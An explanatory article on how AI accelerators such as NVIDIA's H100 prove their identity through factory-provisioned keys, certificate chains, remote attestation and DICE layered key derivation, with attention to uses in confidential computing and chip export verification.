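# Cryptographic identity keys and attestation certificates in AI accelerators

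## What a key inside a chip can prove

AI accelerators are processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Among the best known is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a different secret number, called the device identity key, in the silicon of each H100 and certifies a matching public number. The chip can sign messages with its key. By checking a signature, someone far away can learn that a genuine H100 produced it, which H100 that was, and what firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the chip) it had loaded. This procedure is called remote attestation.

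NVIDIA built its attestation system for customers who rent GPUs from cloud companies and don't want to have to trust them. It has since interested officials and researchers who want to know where the world's AI chips are and whether the chip in a rack is the one on a list. How much either group can learn from a signature depends on the cryptography, which is easiest to follow starting from the serial number.

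### Why a serial number is not enough

An accelerator has a serial number on a label, and usually a copy in memory that software can read. Anyone who can read the number can reproduce it. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that three men conspired to send AI servers to China without a licence and hid the missing servers by staging thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent, but the alleged method is plausible.

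Storing a chip's serial number electronically does little to prove its identity, because a program that imitates a missing chip only has to know the number, which is in the shipping papers. Everyone who checks a serial number also learns it, but the holder of a private key can prove possession of the key without disclosing it.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

A signature scheme starts from two linked numbers. The private key, *d*, is a random whole number that only the signer holds. The public key, *Q*, follows from *d* by a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to undo on an ordinary computer. With elliptic-curve keys, the kind in the H100, the calculation is

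*Q* = *d*·*G*

where *G* is a fixed, public point on a curve and *d*·*G* means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule of addition. The H100's key pair is a 384-bit one, according to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's white paper on the chip's security features. That leaves about 2^384 possible values of *d*, and the best general method of working back from *Q* takes around 2^192 steps. (A large enough quantum computer would change this.)

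A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. The hash of a piece of firmware therefore identifies that exact firmware, and in attestation it is called a measurement.

A signature combines the two. In ECDSA, a common scheme for elliptic-curve keys, the signer computes the hash *h* of the message, picks a fresh random number *k*, and publishes two values:

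*r* = the x-coordinate of *k*·*G*, and *s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k*

All the arithmetic, including the division, is modulo a fixed public number. To check the signature, someone who knows the message, *r*, *s* and the public key *Q* computes the point (*h*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q*. Because *Q* is *d*·*G*, this equals ((*h* + *r*·*d*)/*s*)·*G*, which is *k*·*G*, so its x-coordinate must equal *r*. If anyone has altered the message, *h* is different and the check fails. The signer used the private key *d* to compute *s*, but *s* does not reveal *d*, because an outsider has only one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*.

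When a chip signs, this calculation happens inside the chip, and only *r* and *s* come out.

### Certificates, roots and revocation

A public key by itself is a number that could belong to anybody. A certificate is a small file that holds a public key, a description of whose key it is, and the signature of someone who vouches that the two belong together. The signer's own key also needs someone to vouch for it, so makers use a chain of certificates. For the switch trays in its networking equipment, NVIDIA keeps a root authority at the top, an intermediate authority for identity keys below it, and then a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices. A verifier (the party checking the device, or a service acting for that party) uses the root's public key to check the certificate below it, takes the next public key from that certificate, and repeats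 the process down to the device.

The root signs its own certificate, so nothing else in the chain authenticates it, and the verifier has to get it from a source it already trusts. NVIDIA runs a public site where customers can download root certificates for some of its network hardware. The source matters because a forger can build a root and a whole chain in which every signature checks out, and only a comparison with NVIDIA's real root exposes the forgery.

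A certificate still verifies after the key it covers is stolen, because the theft doesn't change the certificate's signature. Makers handle this by revoking certificates, either by publishing a list of those that should no longer be accepted or by running an online service that reports each certificate's status. Nertney includes a revocation check among the steps for H100 customers and warns that an offline verifier may be relying on stale data.

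### One challenge and one answer

A signature can be copied as easily as a serial number, so if a chip always signed the same message, an impostor could record the result and replay it. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip must sign a report containing it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains that the nonce lets the verifier determine that the chip produced the evidence for the current check. Nertney specifies at least 128 random bits, which allows some 3.4 × 10^38 values, too many for anyone to collect answers in advance.

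One exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier draws a nonce and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the nonce into a report with the measurements it took of its firmware and configuration, and signs the report. On the H100 a separate attestation key does the signing, and the device identity key signs the certificate for that attestation key.
3. The chip returns the report, the signature and its certificates.
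4. The verifier checks the certificates from the root down and confirms that the maker has revoked none of them.
5. The verifier takes the attestation key's public half from its certificate and checks the signature on the report.
6. The verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurements with the reference values, the maker's signed list of correct measurements.

Certificates are public, so a fake chip can present a real chip's certificates and they will pass, but it lacks the private key needed to sign the report. An old report from a real chip has a valid signature over the wrong nonce. Altered firmware produces a measurement that isn't on the maker's list, and editing the report in transit invalidates its signature.

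### What a valid answer supports

A valid answer to the verifier's challenge shows that whatever produced it could use a private key whose public half the maker certified. Concluding that NVIDIA made the chip takes two more premises: that NVIDIA certified keys only for its own chips, and that the private key exists only in the chip. Nertney writes that NVIDIA burns the key into fuses, which are elements in the silicon that can be written only once, and destroys every other copy during manufacture. An outsider has to take the company's word for that. Even if both premises are true, the operator may have passed the challenge to a genuine chip in another building.

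A key can identify an individual chip. No two chips should share a key, so the same public key on Monday and on Friday means the same chip. When a verifier first encounters a chip, it learns only that the chip is genuine and has a certain identifier. To confirm that this is the chip on a purchase order, the verifier also needs a record, made earlier by someone reliable, that links the identifier to the order.

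Attestation can show whether a chip is running the expected firmware version. NVIDIA signs all the firmware for its GPUs, and the H100 runs nothing else, but an old version with a known security hole is still authentic NVIDIA firmware. Detecting it requires comparing the chip's measurements with reference values for the expected release. The comparison covers only the parts of the chip's state that the maker chose to measure, and a match does not show that the code is free of flaws.

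*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is an informational IETF document, not a standard. It defines trust as a choice that one party makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can inform the choice. It also separates the verifier, which assesses the evidence, from the relying party, which decides what to do about it. On this account, an attestation report is an input to somebody's decision, so "absolute" is the wrong word in NVIDIA's slogan for its attestation services, "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

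### What the signature leaves open

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the fields in a GPU attestation result. They include the nonce, the hardware model, a device identifier, and whether the driver and start-up firmware versions match their reference files. These fields describe the chip and its software, but people would also like to have other kinds of facts.

A signature from a chip's key does not by itself prove where the chip is. An H100 in Virginia and an H100 in Shenzhen produce equally valid signatures, because the calculation doesn't depend on location. Estimating location takes a separate measurement, in practice the time a signed reply needs to reach servers at known places. In this scheme, the signature shows that the reply came from the right chip.

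A key inside a chip also cannot prove who controls the chip. The key stays in the chip through sale, theft or smuggling, so the chip responds to a new holder's verifier just as it did to the old one's.

An attestation report also doesn't show what computation the chip is running. The same firmware and driver can train a large language model or run a weather simulation, and the measurements will be identical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, treats metering as a separate mechanism. It notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power draw, but that using them for governance would take additional logic.

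The hardest gap to close is that signatures can't rule out the existence of other chips, however many are collected. Valid answers from a thousand chips show that those chips exist, but not whether there are a thousand more. A chip also can't sign anything without power, for example while it is in a shipping crate.

### Who wants these proofs

The most developed use of chip identity is in cloud computing, where customers send private data or valuable models to machines that someone else owns. A confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* explains that this design treats the system administrators and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) as untrusted. The GPU also has to be inside the protected zone, and it must prove its identity before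 it can join. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, but encryption doesn't protect data from whoever is at the other end. Without the identity check, the operator could put a program that imitates a GPU there and read everything the customer sent to it.

Attestation can also protect a manufacturer when the possible attacker is the customer, who owns the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside its devices and releases the decryption key only after a device passes attestation.

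Nertney says that hardware attestation gives a data centre confidence, when equipment arrives, that nobody meaningfully modified it in transit without leaving a detectable trace. That seems right for changes to the firmware and for a counterfeit chip. It also holds for a genuine chip substituted for the one ordered, if the buyer has the expected identifier to compare. But it is hard to see how the chip's own signature would help detect an extra component soldered to the board beside it.

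Most governance proposals have not yet been put into practice. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could check whether chips have stayed where their licences allow. They suggest a central register of chip serial numbers and owners, with random requests that an owner ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. They also discuss site inspections in which staff would check the serial numbers of a random sample. They concede that serial numbers may be forgeable, and recommend using them as a quick screen, with cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip as the stronger but slower confirmation. Attestation would have exposed dummy servers like those in the New York indictment, unless someone had arranged for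 a real chip to answer in their place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* proposes that inspectors trace random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly using unique identifiers that are hard to spoof, to catch chips being diverted to undeclared computing clusters. If every chip is registered when it is made, a missing one shows up as a gap in the records. This works only if the register is complete, because a key can make an entry hard to fake but can't reveal a chip that nobody entered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* likewise treats a secured supply chain as the basis for both physical inspection and on-chip location checks. A complete register may be achievable, since fewer than two dozen facilities made chips on the most advanced processes as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

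These users also face different opponents. Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among those the H100's protections are not meant to withstand. A cloud customer may accept that risk, believing that a large provider has little reason to take its own GPUs apart in a laboratory. A state hiding chips from treaty inspectors has the chips, a laboratory and plenty of time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification (2026)* is motivated by the concern that an adversary with physical access could extract the key.

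## How the key gets into the chip at manufacture

Every H100 is made from the same set of masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon, so they all have the same circuits. A secret unique to one chip must therefore come from outside the design. The manufacturer adds the secret and issues a certificate for it in a step called provisioning, normally while the chip is in test equipment and still held by the manufacturer or its contractors.

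NVIDIA has published little about how it provisions GPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) name the lack of public specifications as the first obstacle to studying the H100's security. They pieced much of the design together from patents and intercepted messages. The general provisioning sequence is still well understood because every chip maker has to solve the same problems.

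### From random number to locked chip

Provisioning starts with an unpredictable random number. It can come from a circuit on the chip that samples electrical noise, or from a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates and protects keys. Raw noise is usually biased, so the generator first passes it through a hash or a similar function.

A long key isn't necessarily hard to guess. Suppose a faulty generator could only ever produce 2^32 different keys, each of them 384 bits long. An attacker could compute all 4.3 billion key pairs in advance and look up any chip's private key from its certificate. Some chips would also share a key by accident. Among *N* chips there are about *N*²/2 pairs, and with *b* bits of real randomness each pair matches with probability 1/2^*b*, so the expected number of matching pairs is

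*N*² / 2^(*b*+1)

If 4.2 million chips (2^22) each get an identity from 32 random bits, about 2,048 pairs are expected to share one. With 256 bits, the expected number is below 10^-64. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) addresses the same concern with two rules. It specifies DICE, a scheme in which a chip derives its keys from one secret value. The secrets of different chips must be uncorrelated and statistically unique, and each must be long enough for the keys that depend on it, since no derived key can be stronger than the secret.

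Next, the maker writes the number into the chip. Most on-chip memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so makers use fuses. An electrical fuse is a thin conducting link. A strong pulse of current breaks it, and a sensing circuit then reads the link as a 1 instead of a 0. An antifuse works the other way round, with a high voltage puncturing an insulating layer to create a connection. Both keep their state without power. Some fuses fail to burn cleanly, so designers add spare bits or an error-correcting code.

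A fuse burned to 1 can't go back to 0, but a 0 can still be burned to 1, and that is enough to leak a key. An attacker who could still operate a finished chip's programming circuit could burn the first bit of the key and check whether the chip's signatures still match the same public key as before the burn. A match means the bit was already 1, and a mismatch means it was 0. Repeating this for all 384 bits would destroy the chip's key but reveal its original value to the attacker. To prevent this, makers also burn a lock that disables further writing to the key's fuses.

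A second protection limits which parts of the GPU can read the key. Gu and colleagues, drawing on NVIDIA's patents, report that only the Secure Processor (SEC2) engine can access the device identity key. They also cite an NVIDIA conference talk that assigns attestation to a different engine, the Foundation Security Processor. They couldn't determine which engine handles attestation because NVIDIA keeps the GPU's side of the design closed. Both engines are inside the GPU's trusted boundary, however, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice does not affect security.

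If the chip generated its own key pair, it keeps the private key *d*, calculates the public key *Q* = *d*·*G*, and sends *Q* out through the test equipment, normally in a certificate signing request. The chip signs this small file with the private key, which shows that the sender holds that key but not that the sender is a chip. A new chip has no earlier key with which to prove what it is, so the maker's certificate authority accepts the request because it came from a tester in a building that the maker controls or trusts. Everything that attestation later shows about the chip depends on the authority having been right to accept that request.

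The authority then signs a certificate that ties the public key to an identifier for the chip. The certificate doesn't need to be secret, so the maker can store it on the device, in a database, or both.

The maker closes test and debug access last. Testers look for defects by reading the chip's internal state through scan chains, which link its one-bit registers into long lines so that their contents can be shifted out, and through JTAG, a standard debugging port. Either could leak a key if left open, so the maker burns more fuses to move the chip from a manufacturing state to a production state, in which the hardware blocks most test commands. Makers often keep a way to debug faulty chips that customers return, so the Trusted Computing Group's rules for DICE assume that a debug mode may exist. They allow debugging to begin only at reset, or when software that runs after the key derivation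 turns it on. While debugging is on, any attempt to read the chip's secret must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.

Nertney writes that the H100's JTAG port is off while the GPU is in confidential mode, a setting that the machine's operator can turn on and off. This doesn't establish whether NVIDIA closes the port at the factory, or whether the port could reach the identity key in other modes.

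### Where the secret first exists

Chip makers differ most in where the secret is created, which determines who could ever have had a copy. Richardson's *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys and Trust Anchors* (2025), a draft still in progress, aims to name the methods makers use and deliberately doesn't evaluate them. Most of these methods follow one of three designs.

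With key injection, an HSM or another machine outside the chip generates the key pair, and the tester writes the private key into the fuses. The HSM and the tester have therefore both held a copy of the private key, and their logs or backups may contain one too. Anyone with administrator access to those machines may also have had access to the key, as may a contractor's staff if a contractor runs the test floor. Injection is still attractive because it saves expensive test time, a dedicated machine is a well-tested source of randomness, and the chip needs no key-generation circuit.

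One variant of injection makes it pointless to destroy the copies. The maker keeps a single master secret *M* and calculates the secret for chip *i* as

*S*ᵢ = HMAC(*M*, IDᵢ)

where ID is the chip's serial number or similar identifier and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. This spares the maker from storing a long list, but whoever holds *M* can recalculate every chip's secret at any time, including those of chips sold years ago.

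With on-chip generation, the chip produces the secret key from its own noise circuit and burns it into its fuses. Only the public key leaves the chip. If the design works as described, nobody outside the chip ever holds a copy of the secret key, so the maker has none to destroy. Outsiders still have to trust the noise circuit, because a designer who secretly weakened it could guess the keys, which would look random to everyone else.

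In the third design, the chip regenerates its secret from random variations in its manufacture instead of storing it. A circuit that does this is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. A common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before anything is written to it, depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but is roughly the same each time a given chip powers on. A single wrong bit makes the key useless, so the maker has to add error correction.

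The usual method works like this. At the factory the chip reads its pattern *w*, picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code, and stores the helper data

*h* = *w* ⊕ *c*

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At a later power-up the chip reads a slightly different pattern, *w*′. It calculates *w*′ ⊕ *h*, which is *c* with a few errors in it, corrects those errors to get *c* exactly, and recovers the original pattern as *c* ⊕ *h*. Hashing that pattern gives the key.

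The simplest code repeats one bit five times to form each codeword. If the pattern is 01101 and the codeword is 11111, the helper data are their XOR, 10010. If the third cell flips at the next power-up, the chip reads 01001. XORing that with the helper data gives 11011, whose majority bit is 1, so the chip recovers the codeword 11111. But if each cell has a 10% chance of flipping, three or more of the five will flip about 0.86% of the time, and a 256-bit key built this way would be wrong on roughly nine power-ups in ten. Real designs need stronger codes and more cells.

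The helper data aren't secret, although they leak part of the pattern. In the example, they narrow five cells to two possibilities, leaving one secret bit. Nobody chooses a PUF's secret, and no fuses hold it for a laboratory to examine when the power is off. Whether anyone ever had a copy depends on the factory. A tester that reads out the raw pattern, for instance to check its quality, has enough information to calculate the key. If the maker uses the PUF only to encrypt a key that it injected from outside, the same parties could hold copies as with any injected key.

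The Trusted Computing Group lets the manufacturer provision the secret in any way consistent with its DICE specification, and notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know the secret, depending on the method used. A chip can therefore comply with DICE even if its manufacturer has a copy of the secret.

### What NVIDIA has stated about the H100

In a brief account in Nertney's white paper, NVIDIA says it burns a separate ECC-384 private key into each H100 and keeps the matching public key. It says that "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process".

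The reference to destroying copies implies that the private keys were, for some time, also stored somewhere other than the fuses. That fits key injection better than on-chip generation, which would more naturally be described by saying that the key never leaves the chip. The evidence isn't conclusive because the wording is loose. Taken literally, it would also cover the copy in the fuses, and "copies" could mean only the traces left in a chip's working memory while it burns its own fuses. Nertney doesn't specify where the copies were, how long they lasted or who destroyed them.

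An outsider cannot check that leftover copies of the private key were destroyed. A copy produces signatures just as valid as the chip's own, and destroying it changes nothing in the chip that anyone could inspect. Copies would also be easy to keep, since a 384-bit private key takes up 48 bytes and the keys of a million GPUs would fit in 48 megabytes. An independent auditor who watched the process and examined the machines would supply evidence, but only about the machines and days the auditor saw.

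The H100 has one outside validation. Corsec, a consultancy that worked on the project with NVIDIA, reports in its announcement *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip passed at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The programme behind the standard tests modules and algorithms, so a pass is a reason to think that the H100's cryptography works as specified, but it has little bearing on whether a copy of a key survived in the factory.

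Destroying the copies of the private keys wouldn't stop NVIDIA from creating a fake chip, since whoever runs the certificate authority can certify a new key. But the new key would have a different public half, so a customer who had recorded the old one would notice. Someone with a copied key could impersonate a particular GPU without changing its public key, so the copies matter even to people who trust NVIDIA's certificates.

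NVIDIA's later documents add little. The updated white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), still refers to a key fused onto the GPU but omits the statement about destroyed copies. The update dropped the whole GPU attestation section that contained this statement, so the omission is weak evidence that the factory process changed. For the switch systems in its GB200 racks, NVIDIA states that the identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". This describes the finished product, and would be true whether the chip generated the keys itself or NVIDIA injected them and erased all other copies.

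The public key that NVIDIA keeps goes into the chip's Device Identity Certificate. Nertney explains that a customer's software can get this certificate from the GPU or from the NVIDIA Device Identity Service, which looks it up by the Per Device Identifier (PDI) embedded in every GPU chip. The PDI is a 64-bit number, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, the manual for its GPU management library. Software can read it with an ordinary function call, so it is not secret. A fake chip could report a real chip's PDI, but it would still lack the private key. For the lookup to work, the factory must have recorded the correct public key for each PDI.

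### Root, product and factory authorities

A busy factory needs new chip certificates all day, so the key that signs them has to be in a connected machine. A root key may sign only a handful of certificates in its life, so the maker can keep it in a machine with no network connection that staff switch on only when needed. Makers therefore use the root key to sign certificates for a few product-level authorities, which in turn sign certificates for the issuing authorities at particular factories. If one factory has a problem, the maker can revoke that factory's authority without replacing the root certificate that verifiers already hold.

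NVIDIA uses this kind of split in the three-level certificate chain for its switch trays, which hold the chips that connect a rack's GPUs to one another. The chain certifies the tray's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate security chip that has its own keys. NVIDIA's document on the chain covers the TPM, not the GPU. An internal NVIDIA service stores and manages the root, though NVIDIA does not describe it as offline. The key for the product-level authority, which covers TPM identities, is at NVIDIA's headquarters. The facility authorities below that authority certify individual devices directly.

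Each device signs its attestation answers with an Initial Attestation Key, whose private half is in the TPM. The TPM also has an endorsement key, which can only decrypt. The TPM's manufacturer certifies the endorsement key, so the factory can use it to recognise the chip before certifying it, which it can't do with a new GPU. In the usual TPM procedure, the certificate authority encrypts a random value so that only a TPM holding both the endorsement key and the new attestation key will release it. If the value comes back, the attestation key is inside a TPM that its manufacturer vouches for, and the authority doesn't have to rely only on the cable to the test bench to identify the chip.

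NVIDIA describes the attestation key as derived from the TPM's endorsement hierarchy, a family of keys that a TPM calculates from a seed stored inside it. Anyone with a copy of the seed could calculate the attestation key too, so relying on the key also means trusting a second company, the one that provisioned the TPM, not to have kept a copy.

Other NVIDIA products show signs of a similar arrangement. NVIDIA's public certificate site lists a device root certificate with two levels of intermediate certificates under it. The site also lists the *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, which covers switch trays of the newer Vera Rubin generation. The lowest authorities under that root have numbered names, beginning with ICA01 and ICA02. The numbers could stand for factories, but they could also stand for production lines or years.

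The factory also has to choose which of a chip's keys to certify. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes specifications for data-centre hardware, calls the chosen key the anchor point. A key stored in fuses never changes, so its certificate can be used for the life of the chip. Some chips instead derive their identity key from other inputs. If one of those inputs changes, the chip gets a new key pair and the old certificate no longer matches it.

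## How firmware is mixed into the chip's keys: DICE

An identity key in fuses stays the same for the life of a chip, whatever firmware the chip runs. If an attacker takes over the firmware, the chip's signatures still verify. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) calculates keys from the chip's own secret and a hash of the code about to run, so different code produces different keys.

The Trusted Computing Group wrote the DICE standard for designers of programmable components that have no TPM. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* (2018) lists only three things a chip needs: a way to compute hashes, a unique device secret (UDS) of at least 256 bits, and a way to hide that secret from everything except DICE. Many ordinary microcontrollers already had all three. DICE has since reached data-centre hardware, including NVIDIA's network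 adapters and Caliptra, an open design for a security block that chip makers can build into their processors.

### The trouble with a single fixed key

The firmware hashes in an attestation report have to be calculated by something on the chip other than the main firmware, before that firmware starts, and the firmware must be unable to change them afterwards. If the main firmware hashed itself and signed the result with the fixed key, an attacker who replaced it could make the new version sign the old version's hash, which is not secret. The verifier would then receive a fresh nonce, the expected hash and a valid signature from a chip running the attacker's code.

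A leak of a fixed key is also hard to recover from. If a firmware bug exposes the key, the maker can fix the bug, but the fuses still hold the same key. Anyone who copied it can still impersonate the chip and sign reports that list the patched firmware.

Makers can reduce both risks by letting only a small, separate engine use the key, as NVIDIA does in the H100. But that engine runs firmware too, and a bug there would expose the key just as permanently.

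### The first secret

DICE is a small piece of code or circuitry that runs every time the chip resets, before any ordinary firmware. It is usually in read-only memory (ROM), which the maker fixes in the silicon. The standard calls the firmware that runs directly after DICE the first measured code. Older versions called it the first *mutable* code, but the Trusted Computing Group changed the name because some chips keep this code in ROM too, where it can't be altered.

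At each reset, DICE does the following.

1. It hashes the first measured code, F₁. It may add hardware settings that affect how the code runs.
2. It combines that hash with the UDS to get a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It puts the CDI where only F₁ can read it, and starts F₁.

The standard permits two formulas for the second step, where ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

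CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(F₁))  or  CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(F₁))

Both formulas are one-way, so someone who knows the CDI and the hash of the firmware can't work back to the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group notes that HMAC protects the UDS better. With a 256-bit hash function, HMAC gives about 256 bits of security and plain hashing gives about half that. Makers can choose either formula without affecting compatibility, since nobody outside the chip calculates a CDI.

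The third step is essential because a malicious F₁ that could read the UDS could look up the hash of the genuine version, put both into the formula and obtain the genuine version's CDI. Some chips block access by keeping the UDS in memory that can be read only once per reset. Others allow reads only while the processor is executing DICE's own instructions, or give the job to a separate coprocessor.

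### One secret for each layer

Most chips start in stages, with a small loader that checks and launches a larger program, which launches another. DICE repeats its calculation at each handover. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft out for public review, sets out the rule: each layer combines its own CDI with the next layer's measurement, and passes on the result as the next layer's CDI. For three layers of firmware, F₁, F₂ and F₃, with C for each layer's CDI:

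C₁ = HMAC(UDS, H(F₁))
C₂ = HMAC(C₁, H(F₂))
C₃ = HMAC(C₂, H(F₃))

(The standard counts from layer 0.) Each layer erases its own secret before handing over control. If layer 1 left C₁ in memory, layer 2 could use it to calculate the secret of any other version of layer 2, just as a malicious F₁ could with the UDS.

A program can't always erase its secret before launching another program. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a public specification that settles many details the standard leaves open, covers programs such as hypervisors, which stay active and launch other programs over time. A hypervisor needs its secret for each launch, so it must hide the secret from everything it launches and destroy it once it has nothing more to launch.

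### Certificates made at start-up

The CDIs are secret, so the chip can't show them to a verifier. Instead, it derives a key pair from each layer's CDI. In Google's profile, the chip runs the CDI through a key-derivation function, a relative of HMAC that turns one secret into others, and uses the output as the seed for a private key. It then computes the public key from the private key. The calculation has no random input, so the same chip with the same firmware gets the same key pair at every start and doesn't need to store it.

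Each layer also acts as a certificate authority for the next. Before starting layer 2, layer 1 calculates layer 2's key pair, writes a certificate containing layer 2's public key and the hash H(F₂), and signs the certificate with its own private key. Layer 2 does the same for layer 3. The last layer signs the report, which includes the verifier's nonce, with its own key or with a separate attestation key that it certifies.

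A verifier checks the certificates' signatures and compares the hash in each certificate with the reference values. If an attacker has replaced F₂, the certificate from layer 1 contains the hash of the replacement. The replacement can't change that hash, because layer 1 erased its secret before layer 2 started, but it could put any hash in layer 3's certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), another review draft, therefore makes trust in one layer depend on all the layers before it.

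The certificates need to include the hashes because a verifier without the UDS can't tell from a public key which firmware produced it. The same draft requires every changeable input to a CDI to appear in the evidence the chip presents, so if a layer's secret changes, at least one visible field must change too.

Because DICE mixes the firmware hash into the secret from which it derives each layer's keys, the keys stay the same across restarts until the firmware changes. Certificates can therefore be reused from one day to the next, and the keys can protect stored data. A chip could instead create and certify a random key pair for each layer at every start. This would give much the same evidence, since the certificate already lists the hash, but it would require a good source of randomness at every start and lose both benefits. The drawback of derived keys is that a leaked secret remains useful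 for as long as verifiers accept the firmware it belongs to.

Derived keys are a problem under FIPS 140-3, the standard that the H100 passed. The standard requires keys to come from an approved random generator, and restarting that generator from the same seed at each power-up may be impossible or undesirable. The Attestation Architecture draft suggests creating each key once, using the CDI's ingredients as an input to the generator, and storing the key encrypted. The chip calculates the encryption key from the CDI at every start, so after a firmware change it gets a different encryption key and can't decrypt the old private key.

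### A leak and a patch, worked through

Suppose a chip has three layers: a small loader (F₁), a program that manages the hardware (F₂) and a program that answers attestation requests (F₃). The table gives each layer's firmware hash and secret. The four-character values are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Layer | Hash before the patch | Secret before the patch | Hash after the patch | Secret after the patch |
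|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a17c | 5e02 | a17c | 5e02 |
| 2 | 93d4 | **b8f1** | 4b09 | c35d |
| 3 | 20ce | 7a66 | 20ce | 1f98 |

An attacker finds a bug in F₂ that lets outsiders read its memory, and copies layer 2's secret, b8f1. The attacker can then calculate layer 2's private key on an ordinary laptop. The hash of F₃, 20ce, is public, so the attacker can also calculate layer 3's secret, HMAC(b8f1, 20ce) = 7a66. With these secrets and the chip's public certificates, the laptop can answer any challenge as if it were that chip running approved firmware.

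The maker fixes the bug and releases a new F₂ whose hash is 4b09. At the next start, layer 1 calculates HMAC(5e02, 4b09) and gets c35d. The attacker knows the new hash but not 5e02, which layer 1 erased before F₂ ran. Calculating 5e02 from b8f1 would mean reversing HMAC. Layer 3's secret also changes, to 1f98, although F₃ is unchanged. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* also describes how updating one layer changes the secrets of that layer and all later ones.

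According to Embedded Computing Design, patching the code "will automatically re-key the device", but the old keys still work. The attacker can use them to keep impersonating the chip as it was before the patch, because the old certificates have valid signatures and effectively never expire. A chip without a trustworthy clock can't date its certificates, so Google's profile lets it use 22 March 2018, the day the DICE standard came out, as the start date and 31 December 9999 as the end date.

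The patch therefore protects a verifier only if the verifier stops accepting 93d4. The Attestation Architecture draft lets makers revoke firmware by listing its hash in a revocation entry, in place of a certificate's serial number. One entry revokes every certificate with that hash, on every chip. Chips whose honest owners have not yet updated also fail the check, which is reasonable because anyone could have stolen their secrets in the same way.

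Reinstalling the old F₂ doesn't help the attacker get the new secrets. Layer 1 would calculate b8f1 again, which the attacker already has, and a verifier with current reference values would detect the old hash.

### What a patch can't repair

DICE hashes each piece of firmware when the chip loads it. An attacker who exploits a bug in F₂ while it is running, without changing the stored copy, leaves the hash and the secret unchanged. The draft architecture defines a warning flag for environments that the chip doesn't measure again after loading them, but the flag doesn't show whether an environment has been compromised. A verifier can learn only that the chip started with firmware that has a known vulnerability.

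A flaw in the first layer is more serious. If the attacker in the example had copied 5e02 from layer 1, a new F₂ would not help, because the attacker could combine 5e02 with the new hash just as the chip does. The maker would have to change F₁, which it can't do on chips it has already sold if F₁ is in ROM.

Even where the maker can update F₁, the chip may lose its recognised identity as a result. In one common arrangement, the maker certifies the key pair derived from C₁, which the Trusted Computing Group calls the DeviceID. A new F₁ gives a new C₁ and a new DeviceID, so the factory certificate no longer matches. The maker then has to certify the chip again, when it may already be in a customer's rack. Normally the chip could show which chip it is by signing the request with its old key, but after a leak the attacker has that key too. The DICE standard recommends re-certification where a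 change requires it, but gives little guidance on how often to change the first layer or how to link the new identity to the old, beyond stating that the "manufacturer must cope with this". Makers usually respond by keeping F₁ very small and almost never changing it.

No firmware update repairs a leaked UDS, because every secret in the chain, for every past and future version, follows from it.

The DICE code is a further exception. The standard allows two kinds, one that nobody can alter after manufacture and one that the maker can update through a secure process, because complex processors sometimes need repairs at this level. DICE doesn't measure itself, so an update normally leaves the CDI, the keys and all the reported hashes unchanged. Someone who controlled the maker's update process could install a version that copied the UDS, and a verifier would see no difference. The Trusted Computing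 Group states that users have to inherently trust the update process.

### A fixed device key beside changing firmware keys

Google's profile avoids re-certification by deriving one key pair directly from the UDS, without a firmware hash. The maker certifies the public key at the factory. At every start, DICE uses the private key once, to sign a certificate for the key pair derived from C₁, then destroys the private key before any firmware runs.

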